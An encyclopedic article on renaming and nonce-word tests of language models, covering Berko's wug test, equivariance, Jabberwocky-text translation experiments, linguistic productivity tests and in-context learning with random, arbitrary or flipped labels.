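# Renamed-term and nonce-word tests of language models

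## What a renaming test is and what it is meant to show

A renaming test measures how much a language model's success at a task depends on the task's usual wording. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The tester takes a task the model does well, replaces its familiar terms with invented or arbitrary ones while keeping the relations between them the same, and compares the model's scores on the two versions. The comparison is meant to distinguish internalised structure, a learned grasp of the task's relations that works under any names, from lexical anchoring, a dependence on the particular words that usually come with the task. Either can produce a high score on an ordinary test.

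The inference "All sparrows are birds. Pip is a sparrow. So Pip is a bird" stays valid if "dax" replaces "sparrow" and "wug" replaces "bird" throughout: "All daxes are wugs. Pip is a dax. So Pip is a wug." The conclusion follows even though nobody knows what a dax is. But if "sparrow" becomes "dax" in one premise and "blick" in the other, the result is "All daxes are wugs. Pip is a blick. So Pip is a wug." The conclusion no longer follows, because nothing connects Pip with wugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* states the same condition for its opening example, which is valid so long as the terms mean the same in the premises and the conclusion.

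Consistent renaming also requires that no two terms share a replacement. Merging two terms leaves valid inferences valid, but it can also make a fallacy valid. For example, "All sparrows are birds. Pip is a bird. So Pip is a sparrow" is a fallacy. If "sparrow" and "bird" both become "dax", it turns into "All daxes are daxes. Pip is a dax. So Pip is a dax", which is trivially valid. A logic test needs some fallacies for the model to reject, and after such a merger its answer key would wrongly list this inference as invalid.

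### Berko's wugs

The word "wug" comes from a 1958 study by Jean Berko, *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, which asked whether young children know rules of English or have only memorised words. A child who says "witches" may have memorised the plural, but a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of "gutch", a word Berko made up, cannot have. Berko invented nonce words (pronounceable words with no established meaning) that followed English sound patterns, and put them on 27 picture cards. For "wug", the experimenter pointed to one bird-like animal, called it a wug, then pointed to two of them and let the child finish the sentence "There are two ___." The children were between four and seven. Twelve college graduates took the same test, and their answers served as the key.

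In Berko's test, 91% of the children said "wugs". Only 36% said "tasses" for "tass", though 91% could produce "glasses", the real word on which Berko had modelled it. Berko concluded that the children had a simpler rule than adults have: add an "s" or "z" sound, and leave alone any word that already ends in a hissing sound. The errors fit this well, since 62% of the children said "one tass, two tass", and said it with conviction. Berko based this interpretation on the pattern of right and wrong answers across items. The drop of 55 percentage points from "glasses" to "tasses" would not have supported it alone, because it could also have meant that the children had no rule at all.

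A right answer on a nonce word rules out memory of that word, but it leaves open whether the speaker applied a general rule or relied on similar words. Half of the adults gave "bang" or "bung" as the past tense of the invented verb "bing", following the small family of verbs that includes "ring" and "sing". People can evidently inflect a new word by its resemblance to a few they already know.

Psychologists kept using nonce words, and computational linguists adopted them. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) describes them as now common in work on reasoning, because they put a model in the position of a learner who knows little or nothing about the thing in question. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) applied Berko's test to language models, with thirty invented words in each of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish.

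### The principle stated exactly

Write x for a problem, f(x) for a solver's answer to it, and π for a renaming that gives each chosen term one new name and no two terms the same name. A solver that uses only the structure of the problem satisfies

f(π(x)) = π(f(x)).

Answering the renamed problem must give the same result as answering the original and then renaming the answer. If "bird" is renamed "wug" and the original answer to "What is Pip?" was "a bird", the new answer must be "a wug". A yes/no answer contains no renamed terms, so the condition becomes f(π(x)) = f(x). Mathematicians call the general property equivariance and the yes/no case invariance. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) applies the general property to turning English commands into sequences of actions. Swapping one verb for another in the command should swap the matching actions in the output.

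A solver can meet the condition without being right, for example by answering "yes" to every yes/no question. Any solver that works from structure alone must meet the condition, so a violation shows that a solver is not working from structure alone, but meeting the condition does not show that it is.

It also presupposes a decision about which words count as names. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, divide a vocabulary into interchangeable symbols and symbols with fixed identities, and π may shuffle only the interchangeable ones. In the inference about Pip, "sparrow" and "bird" are interchangeable, while "all" and "are" are fixed. Replacing "all" with "no" would change the problem. Logicians have long made a similar distinction. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical form* (1996), whatever makes the textbook argument about Socrates valid has nothing to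 do with Socrates, men or mortality. Halbach (2020), in *Formal notes on the substitutional analysis of logical consequence*, goes further by defining an argument as valid if and only if no substitution instance of it has true premises and a false conclusion.

A bound variable is a name that a formula or program introduces for its own internal use, and it can be renamed without any change in meaning. In the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, the function that adds one can be written as λx.x + 1 or λy.y + 1. These expressions are alpha-equivalent, meaning that they differ only in the names of bound variables, and they define the same function. Programmers rely on this equivalence when they rename a function's parameter.

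A replacement name in a renaming test must not already be in use in the problem, or the tester has changed the task and will blame the model for the resulting errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the example λx[λy[x(y − 5)]], a function that takes x, then y, and returns x times (y − 5). Suppose the value for x is 2y, where this y is some outside quantity. Substituting it directly gives λy[2y(y − 5)], which is the wrong function because the outside y has become the function's own input. Renaming the inner variable to z first gives the correct λz[2y(z − 5)].

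Ordinary language models are not guaranteed to satisfy the equation. They are transformers, neural networks that look up a separately learned list of numbers for each symbol, so "x" and "y" start out as different lists of numbers. Işık and Li built a transformer that is guaranteed to satisfy it. Their network makes one copy of the input for each interchangeable symbol. In each copy, it gives that symbol a special mark and gives all the other interchangeable symbols a common placeholder. It processes every copy with the same weights (the numbers that training sets) and combines the copies by averaging. Renaming only changes the order of the copies, which does not affect the average, so the answer to a renamed problem is provably the original answer with the same renaming applied. For models without this design, experiments are needed to find out whether the equation holds.

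### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the drop under renaming, which is the score on the original tasks minus the score on the same tasks renamed, in percentage points. A model that solves 90% of the originals and 70% of the renamed versions has a drop of 20 points.

A drop in a model's average score can hide how many individual answers changed, because gains on some problems cancel losses on others. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models puzzles about people standing in a line. Each puzzle had two equivalent wordings, with some premises reworded, such as "Amy is in front of Bob" becoming "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original wording and 72.0% on the other, but it got exactly one of the two versions right on 32.9% of the pairs. Some of these differences are presumably due to chance,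 since the models drew their answers with the usual randomness and can answer the same prompt differently on a second try. Rewording a premise is a different change from renaming a term, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Scores of 70% and 72% are compatible with a model solving both versions of anywhere from 42% to 70% of the problems, and the paired answers are needed to find the actual figure.

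In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2024) proposed alpha-covariance, a measure calculated directly from a model's answers. The tester renames the terms in one problem in n different ways, collects the n answers, undoes the renaming in each, and counts the number of distinct answers, u. The score is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1), so ten renamings that leave three distinct answers score 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78. A model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times gets the maximum score of 1, so testers also need to report accuracy.

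### What goes in place of the old word

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. A common word is often one token and a rare one several, so renaming can change the pieces along with the meaning. In a programming example from *TokDrift* (2025), the Llama-3 model's tokenizer splits the variable name "_sortedLst" into "_sorted", "L" and "st", but splits the respelled name "_sorted_lst" into "_sorted" and "_lst". Testers can control for this through their choice of words. For example, *Instruction Capacity* (2026) narrowed the 123,455 entries of a pronouncing dictionary to 2,220 short nouns, each a single token for all three tokenizers used.

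With that in mind, the replacements in common use differ in what they take away and in what they bring along.

Replacing words with neutral placeholders ("All A are B. Pip is an A.") removes their everyday meaning. It also makes the sentences look like a logic textbook exercise, which may itself be a familiar cue to the model.

A sentence containing a nonce word still has the look and grammar of an ordinary sentence. Testers usually generate nonce words with a program that follows the letter patterns of real words. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, does this and then filters out real English words and unpronounceable strings. It uses nonce words to stop models from answering from remembered facts about the world. Nonce words can still carry associations, though. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) trained a predictor of sensory associations on a language model's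 internal representations of words. For every sense the study examined, the predictor found a dozen invented words that scored above the cut-off, even though the study had excluded any nonce word within one letter of a dictionary word. The four-language version of Berko's test, by contrast, made its nonce words by changing the first consonant of real ones, so they stay very close to words the models know.

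A random string such as "xqvzt" also removes the resemblance to English, but it produces odd tokens. Jiang and Zhai replaced first names with random five-letter strings as a control.

A misleading name is a real word whose ordinary meaning conflicts with its role, as in "All sparrows are fish. Pip is a sparrow. So Pip is a fish." The inference is valid, but knowledge about sparrows makes a solver more likely to call it invalid. Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with disguised actions and objects, is a well-known test of this type. A lower score on such a test may reflect interference from the new word rather than the loss of the old one.

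Shuffling existing terms produces a similar conflict without new vocabulary: "All birds are sparrows. Pip is a bird. So Pip is a sparrow." Every token was already in the original, so unfamiliar tokens are a poor explanation for any change in the score.

### Words that carried knowledge

In all the examples so far the solver never needed to know what a sparrow is, but many tasks depend on what their words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the inference "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son. Therefore, Peter is Greg's cousin." Renaming Peter and Greg doesn't affect whether the inference holds. But if the family words are renamed too, the claim becomes that Greg's dax's wug's fep is Greg's blick, which no solver, human or machine, could check, because the inference depended on the meaning of "cousin" and the renaming removed it. The problem becomes solvable again if the prompt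 also says that anyone's dax's wug's fep is their blick.

How to interpret a drop in performance depends on whether the task can still be solved from the prompt after renaming. If it can, because the prompt fully defines the renamed terms or their meaning never mattered, the drop is evidence of a weakness in the solver. But any solver may do worse when the old words supplied knowledge that the prompt does not restore, so a drop in that case is not evidence of lexical anchoring.

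When a prompt does supply a term's meaning, the model has to use in-context learning, which means doing a new task from material in the prompt, typically worked examples, with no change to the model's weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot versions by the number of examples. Symbol tuning, by contrast, changes the weights through further training on examples with arbitrary labels. In 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that the model could use invented words after a single definition. Given the verb "screeg", GPT-3 wrote of people who "screeghed at each other", which is awkward but passable.

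Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *WinoDict*. They started from sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", in which the verb determines whom "they" refers to. They then replaced "feared" with a nonce verb, "plested". Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, one of the largest models of its day, got 95.6% of the original sentences right after five examples. With the nonce word and no definition, it got 52.0%, where guessing gives 50%. That drop of 43.6 points shows only that the deciding word was missing. The drop of interest is the one that remained when a dictionary definition was added, which brought the score to 78.6%, still 17 points below the score on the original sentences.

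A little of the 17-point loss comes from the longer text, since adding an unneeded definition to the original sentences lowered PaLM's score by 1.8 points. Replacing the definition with a synonym raised the score to 88.4%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in using a definition. Giving the new meaning to an existing word was harder than giving it to a nonce word (75.6%), as one would expect if old meanings interfere. The number of tokens in the new word made no clear difference. People also scored lower on the defined nonce words, with ten volunteers averaging 91.7%, against 96.5% for people on the original sentences in an earlier study.

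A model could also pass a test that defines its new terms by recognising the definition of "plest" as that of "fear" and treating the two words as the same. Eisenschlos and colleagues checked for this with twenty sentences built on meanings that no single English word expresses, such as that of the Spanish "estrenar", to wear something for the first time. PaLM scored 76.0%, close to its main result, though the sample was small.

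How much a prompt has to define depends on which part of a phrase the tester replaces. Jiang and Zhai found that Qwen3.5-27B, a model from Alibaba, scored 87.1% on puzzles that ordered things by which is "more zorbic than" another. The English words "more" and "than" still show that this is a comparison and that "less zorbic than" reverses it. With the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", only a sentence in the prompt gave that information, and accuracy on the reworded puzzles was 54.6%, close to guessing. The prompt defined everything the task required, so this failure counts against the model, at least as tested, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Reasoning can greatly improve accuracy. On the ordinary "in front of" puzzles, GPT-5.4 went from 77.1% without reasoning to 99.9% at its high reasoning setting.

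## Ordinary text with its content words replaced by nonsense

Jabberwocky text is ordinary prose with nonce words in place of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) but the function words and grammatical endings kept. It is named after Lewis Carroll's 1871 poem, in which the slithy toves "did gyre and gimble in the wabe". Carroll's readers had more clues than the models in these experiments, because the poem keeps many English words and forms some of its invented words from real ones. "Slithy", for example, blends "slimy" and "lithe".

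Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, used a program to replace the stem of each content word with a randomly chosen nonce word while keeping the ending. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". The program left articles, pronouns, prepositions and most auxiliary verbs unchanged, along with numerals, capitals and punctuation. Each word had the same replacement throughout a passage. The nonce words resembled few English words, so their spelling gave almost no clues to their meaning.

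Researchers have mostly used Jabberwocky text to remove meaning from an experiment. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) used it to separate what a model represents about grammar from what it represents about meaning. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) did something similar with real words, swapping singular nouns for other singular nouns and past-tense verbs for other past-tense verbs. Brain researchers also use Jabberwocky text as a control, and *From Language to Language-ish* (2020) reports wide agreement among them that it has neither word meanings nor sentence meanings built from them.

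In Lupyan's experiments, a model sees the renamed text π(x) and has to produce the original x without knowing the renaming π. In most other renaming tests, the solver can ignore what a dax is, because the answer depends only on how daxes relate to wugs. The prompt doesn't define the new words, so failure would reveal little about the model. Success is more informative, because whatever the model recovers must come from the remaining text and what it had already learned.

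### Narrowing down a nonsense sentence

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, asked language models to translate Jabberwocky passages into ordinary English. One passage, from an unpublished story, contained the sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". A model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair"; the original was "He dragged a second chair".

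Word order and endings give the first clues to the meaning. "He" is the subject, "-ed" marks a past-tense verb, "a" introduces a single countable thing, and "ghanc", between the article and the noun, probably describes that thing. Young children can use these cues. In a 1957 experiment that Lupyan and Yang recount, Brown showed children aged three to five a picture of hands kneading confetti in a bowl. The children took "sibbing" to mean the action, "any sib" the confetti, and "a sib" an object. But grammar leaves much of the meaning open. Without context, the sentence about the zawk could just as well mean that he bought a used book.

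The neighbouring phrases narrow the meaning much further. Just before, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". Few actions in English fit this pattern of "up" followed by "down", and pulling up a chair and sitting down is the obvious candidate. The man then moves his zawk "to hers", so "ghanc" may well mean "another" and "dwushed" some way of shifting furniture. Next he "whemeed her a naif of phrave", which has the same structure as "poured her a glass of wine". The genre also helps, since past-tense narration about a he and a she, with speech in quotation marks, suggests a scene from fiction. The spelling of the nonce words doesn't help, since "staught" describes a chair here but stands for "United" in "United States" in another of the passages.

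That reconstruction was done by hand. Lupyan and Yang say they have only the vaguest outline of how the models reconstruct the text. A model might identify the topic first and use it to work out the words, or start with small phrases and use them to work out the topic.

Another example shows how much a single surviving cue can contribute. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a Jabberwocky version of an ESPN item about an American football transfer on the day it was posted. The model correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as 88 receptions for 884 yards, presumably because the two numbers in that pattern suggest football. But it got both teams wrong, and although it kept the warning not to forget the player's years of "relative mediocrity", it changed them to years of "steady growth".

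In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 translated a nonce-word version of a Reddit post by someone who wondered whether a kind of Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. o3 produced a post about whether the seasoning MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When the experimenters replaced one nonce word with the original "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef and got the shop, the partner and the confusing label roughly right.

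### Measuring how much comes back

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas chose their examples to illustrate the ability, so the examples don't show how often it works. Lupyan and Yang measured the ability on 150 passages, fifty each from podcast transcripts, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens. Their main results come from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at its medium reasoning setting. They used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each original and each translation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the two lists were, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

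The translations' similarity to their originals averaged 0.59, ranging from 0.34 to 0.99. Any two passages of fiction resemble each other to some extent, so Lupyan and Yang also compared each translation with a randomly chosen original from the same genre, which gave a baseline of 0.43. The models therefore recovered something specific to the passage, but the margin of 0.16 is smaller than one would expect from the showcase examples.

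Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that, in the middle of the range, a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and some right details. In one example, the original sentence described an old mare grazing in a sunny hillside pasture. Its nonsense version, translated alone, became a woman pacing about a small room and scored 0.37. Translated with a longer stretch of the surrounding nonsense, it became a young person playing near a path and scored 0.64.

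They then removed further cues to find out which ones mattered:

| Version of the text | Mean similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Every content word replaced by "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Standard Jabberwocky | 0.589 |
| Punctuation reduced to full stops | 0.560 |
| Auxiliary verbs also replaced | 0.558 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | 0.499 |
| Capitals and numerals removed | 0.476 |

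The BLANK version replaces every content word with the same word, which would ruin a logic test. Here it did not lower the average score, though scores varied more and some passages could no longer be recovered. So the model can often manage without seeing a nonsense word such as "zawk" recur, even though recurring words were individually easier to translate. Removing capitals and numerals lowered scores the most. Without them, a reader can no longer tell names from other nouns, or a football report from a recipe.

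The ability also depends heavily on the kind of model. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, could not do the task, and models trained to follow instructions did it badly. Only reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro did best. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports a converse result. A small Llama model trained on English with systematically disturbed structure still learned the altered language as long as the information about meaning remained complete.

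Nobody has yet given people the same translation task under the same conditions. Lupyan and Yang call the models' performance clearly superhuman, mainly because readers find such passages impenetrable. The nearest human evidence is a 2019 experiment by De Luca and Lupyan, in which adults read a 600-word Jabberwocky children's story once. They were then asked what "stronk", which had replaced "cricket", meant. From a list of options, 38% chose "an insect", compared with 0% of people who had not read the story. People evidently extract more than they notice, but a multiple-choice question about one word is a much easier test than translating a page.

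### Could the models have memorised the passages?

The model had clearly memorized some of the passages. The best translation, which scored 0.99, was of a passage from *Great Expectations* and included the narrator's family name, Pirrip, which the model could not have inferred from the grammar. The function words and punctuation must have been enough for it to identify the novel and recite the passage from memory.

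Lupyan and Yang tested whether the models did better on text from their training data, using nine pairs of passages matched for topic and length. One passage in each pair came from a source known to be in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The known passages averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61, a difference that was not statistically reliable. With only nine pairs, though, a real advantage of that size could easily go undetected. The essays' high scores are stronger evidence that the models can succeed on passages they have not seen. The sports item and the Reddit post also support this, since both appeared too late for the models to have trained on them.

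But a model can know a text's subject without having seen the text. The main example in Lupyan and Yang's abstract comes from a student essay about Wong Kar-wai's film *In the Mood for Love*. The essay named the film's hero, Chow Mo-wan, and the nonsense version changed his name to "Wourge Phrear-gwurr". The model still translated the opening as an introduction to "a man, Chow, who moves into an apartment building with his wife". It can only have got "Chow" by recognising the film, perhaps helped by the hyphen and by the couple moving house. The model hadn't seen the essay before, but it had surely seen descriptions of the film's plot.

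The passage about federal law raises a similar doubt because it came from a published paper. Gemini 3 Pro recovered it, including the name of the state, Massachusetts, when every content word was blanked out. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reply that no model has produced the passage's example, hearing-aid labels. The models write about cigarette warnings instead, which looks more like reconstruction than recall. That seems right for the passage as a whole, but "Massachusetts" could still come from memory of this text or of similar legal cases.

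A text game called *The Gostak*, written almost entirely in invented vocabulary, offers a different check. Models may have seen the dictionaries that players have compiled for it, but those without web access failed completely to translate the game's words until they had played it. After about ten minutes of play, one model had worked out that "dape" means a valid command. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas judge the model's definitions roughly correct.

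### Using a new word where it fits, and only there

Translation shows that models can interpret a nonce word from its surroundings. Speakers of a language also know where a new word should and shouldn't go. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) used invented words to test both kinds of knowledge in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*.

The first test was of coercion, in which a reader reinterprets a word to suit its grammatical setting. For example, "I drank the bottle" means that I drank what was in it. In the nonce version, four sentences establish that a glempkit is a container: Jim rinses it, puts it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim. Four others establish that a tropmir is a substance. The model then chooses between "Then he sipped the glempkit" and "Then he chipped the tropmir". Two human annotators preferred the container sentence 94% of the time. GPT-5.4 preferred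 it 75% of the time and Qwen3-32B 85%, while three of the smaller or cheaper models scored between 49% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

With familiar nouns such as "bottle" and "wine", GPT-5.4 scored 90% and GPT-4o-mini 99%. With renamed nouns, GPT-5.4 fell 15 points to 75% and GPT-4o-mini fell 39 points to 60%. These drops are rough figures, because only the nonce items relied on context sentences to establish the noun's meaning. Still, extending the pattern to a new word is clearly harder than using it with a familiar one, and the weakest models barely manage it.

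Preemption is the opposite habit, in which speakers avoid a phrase that would make sense because people always say it another way. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", though "the sleeping cat" is fine. The same restriction applies to similar adjectives such as "afraid" and "awake". In a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, people partly extended this restriction to invented adjectives. They put new words of the "asleep" type before the noun 62% of the time and other new adjectives 88% of the time.

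Bonial and colleagues compared "the asneld cat" with "the cat that was asneld", and used "blelming" as the ordinary adjective. With real words, GPT-5.4 was stricter than people, choosing the position before the noun for 22.5% of the "asleep" type and 95% of the others. With nonce words the figures were 75% and 65%, so the restriction was slightly reversed. No model came near the human gap of 26 points. The comparison with people is imperfect because they produced sentences while the models chose between them, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the models' own results on real and invented words.

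When asked directly, the models sorted invented adjectives such as "asneld" into the two types with nearly perfect accuracy, but they didn't apply this classification when choosing a sentence. A test with invented verbs gave a milder result. English speakers say "pulled a trailer to me" rather than "pulled me a trailer", whereas verbs of giving and selling allow both orders. GPT-5.4 chose the "pulled me a trailer" order for 20% of the invented hauling verbs and 32.5% of the invented giving verbs, a difference of five items in forty.

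Bonial and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the evidence in training text. Each use of a pattern helps a model extend it, but nothing in the text marks the phrases that speakers avoided. To learn a restriction, a model must learn from the absence of those phrases, which next-word prediction does not directly train it to do.

The choice between "a" and "an" fits this explanation. It also involves a restriction on which form can go with which word, but ordinary text constantly shows the correct form. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied this choice in three small models by looking at the list of numbers each model stores for a token. They found a single direction in those numbers that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. They fitted the direction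 on regular words and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where the first letter is misleading. In Llama-3.2-3B, it classified all 41 exceptions correctly.

They then ran a version of Berko's wug test with tokens that had no spelling, only an invented list of numbers. Each token appeared as a noun in a Chinese sentence that the model had to translate into English. Moving the token along the direction, with everything else fixed, shifted the model's preference from "a" to "an". The model cannot have memorised the article for a token invented for the experiment, so this is good evidence that its behaviour, at least, follows some general rule. The effect did not carry over to explicit questions about how words sound. In the "asneld" test, by contrast, models answered the explicit question correctly but ignored the answer in use.

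*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the neurons that matter for grammar in ordinary English overlap substantially with those that matter in Jabberwocky sentences. This overlap makes it less likely that models process nonsense by a separate mechanism.

### Languages defined only by instructions

Jabberwocky text keeps English grammar but replaces the content words with nonsense. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues also changed the grammar. They described invented languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran each set of instructions fifty times on each of five model setups. The paper covers three kinds of task. The full collection has 14 sets of rules, and they have left the complete results to a second paper.

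One of them tests whether a model is only repeating odd strings from its prompt. All the prompts in the main comparison listed rare English letter pairs. When the instructions asked for an ordinary story, these pairs made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical output. When the instructions presented them as the building blocks of a new language, the figure was 57%. A second task required an extra, irrelevant verb with the ending "-qw" beside each main verb. The models chose verbs less similar to the main verb when told that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning.

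The third task was translation into languages with around fifteen or more rules each. In one of them, "-qw" marks the past tense in one system and the future in another, so copying the ending gives the wrong tense. With reasoning on, Qwen occasionally matched the answer key exactly. A harder language was written mostly in digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and two open models 0. Most of the models could follow unfamiliar rules only when the output still looked somewhat like writing.

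### Pattern matching and thought

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that their results refute the strong form of the "stochastic parrot" view, whose name comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others. They define the strong form narrowly, as the claim that word co-occurrence and similar surface regularities explain everything a model does. They grant that almost all the behaviour they report could count as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough.

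Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas embrace the term "pattern matching", which they consider an ingredient of intelligence. They think the contrast between "real" thinking and "mere" pattern matching misdescribes people. They point to adults who can define an even number correctly but still sometimes call 798 odd, or who leave out lopsided triangles when asked to pick triangles. They see reading a blurred word with the help of its sentence as the same kind of process as recovering "chair" from "zawk".

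Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a newsletter essay from the week the paper appeared, argues the opposite. A person who knows the language wrote the original text, and its structure is still in the prompt. The model transforms that text by calculating probabilities, and according to the essay there is no reason to call this thought. The essay cites Bender and Koller's 2020 argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. On this view, recovery from structure is impressive but unsurprising, because structure is what such a system learns. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) sets out the reply that the hidden variables behind the patterns in text may themselves be properties of meaning.

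The experiments can't settle this, since both sides expect a model to exploit structure and disagree about what to call it. They do count against two simpler accounts. A model can't look up a sentence that nobody had written before, and it can't rely on the words that usually appear near "zawk", because there are none. But the Chow example shows that the prompt doesn't supply everything either, since the name wasn't in it.

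Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas contrast language models with a calculator, which adds by the same procedure whatever the numbers are. They argue that a model can make sense of "zawk" only because it does not keep content and process apart. If so, there is little reason to expect its performance to stay the same when names change, which is what a renaming test looks for. A model that can turn "zawk" back into "chair" may also do the same inside a renamed puzzle and then solve the familiar version, so a tester who puts nonce words into everyday prose can't assume that the everyday meaning is gone.

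## Category labels that are random, arbitrary or reversed

In a classification task, a model sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. A tester can leave the texts in ordinary English and change only the category names. The prompt contains a few labelled reviews, followed by a new one for the model to label. The table shows one such prompt with four kinds of label, and its last row gives the answer that counts as correct.

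| Review | Ordinary | Random | Arbitrary | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish." | positive | negative | bar | negative |
| "Two hours I won't get back." | negative | negative | foo | positive |
| "The whole cast is wonderful." | positive | positive | bar | negative |
| "Dull, and far too long." | negative | positive | foo | positive |
| New: "I laughed all the way home." | positive | positive | bar | negative |

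With ordinary labels, a model can learn the categories from the examples, or it can recognize that the task is about sentiment and rely on what "positive" means. Random labels make the pairing of reviews and labels useless, so only the meaning of the words helps. Arbitrary labels have no helpful meaning, so the model has to learn from the examples what the reviews labeled "bar" have in common. Flipped labels require the same inference, but they also test whether the model can override a meaning it already knows, because it must use "negative" for praise. Swapping the names of two Python functions creates a similar conflict in code.

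Arbitrary and flipped labels rename each category consistently, while random labels give the same category different names within one prompt. Even consistent examples define their labels only loosely. In the table, for example, "foo" could also mean that a review mentions the film's length, and only further examples would rule that out.

### Recognising a task and learning one

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested random labels on six models of up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by no more than five points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. The examples evidently helped in ways that didn't depend on correct labels, such as showing the model what the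 texts looked like and which answers were available.

With two categories, about half of random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. With always-wrong labels, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no examples. One weakness of these results is that some of the models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

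Min and colleagues also used random English words as labels. Models that predicted the label directly scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the proper set. Because the words were paired with the texts at random, there was no rule to learn. The drop therefore shows how much a model gains from seeing the right set of answers, but not whether it could have learned new labels.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that ordinary labels mix together. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the texts and the set of labels, then applies what it already knows. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the pairs. If a model uses recognition alone, its prediction for a new text x satisfies

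p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the texts and labels of the examples. The right-hand side omits which label belongs to which text, so shuffling the labels among the reviews would not change the answer.

Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract labels (numbers, letters or symbols). They randomly reassigned the abstract labels to categories for every prompt, because models associated even "0" with "negative". Across 16 datasets and three model families, scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew or saw more examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about ten points above guessing after eight examples. Scores with abstract labels rose with both model size and number of examples, though small models gained nothing from extra examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3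 and OPT models scored as well with abstract labels as with ordinary ones.

Min and colleagues' result holds best for smaller models and short prompts. Random labels do more harm as models get larger and prompts get longer. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed the two abilities during training and found that they compete, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

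### A new name or a new distinction

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trend on seven tasks, using "foo" and "bar" as labels and 16 examples per category. These labels reduced accuracy very little in large models and much more in small ones. Some tasks needed a very large model. When Google's PaLM had to decide whether one sentence follows from another using arbitrary labels, it was close to guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion.

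It is less clear what the large models had learned. A model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to learn that the arbitrary label "bar" means praise. Pan and colleagues concede that models may connect the examples to concepts from training, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

Wei and colleagues kept the labels "foo" and "bar" but also replaced words in the texts with other words from the same prompt. With every word replaced, even the largest models failed to beat guessing on almost all the datasets. These inputs lacked the function words and endings that the translators of Jabberwocky text had to work from. Success with arbitrary labels therefore depended on understanding the texts, as one would expect if the models were mostly naming distinctions they already had.

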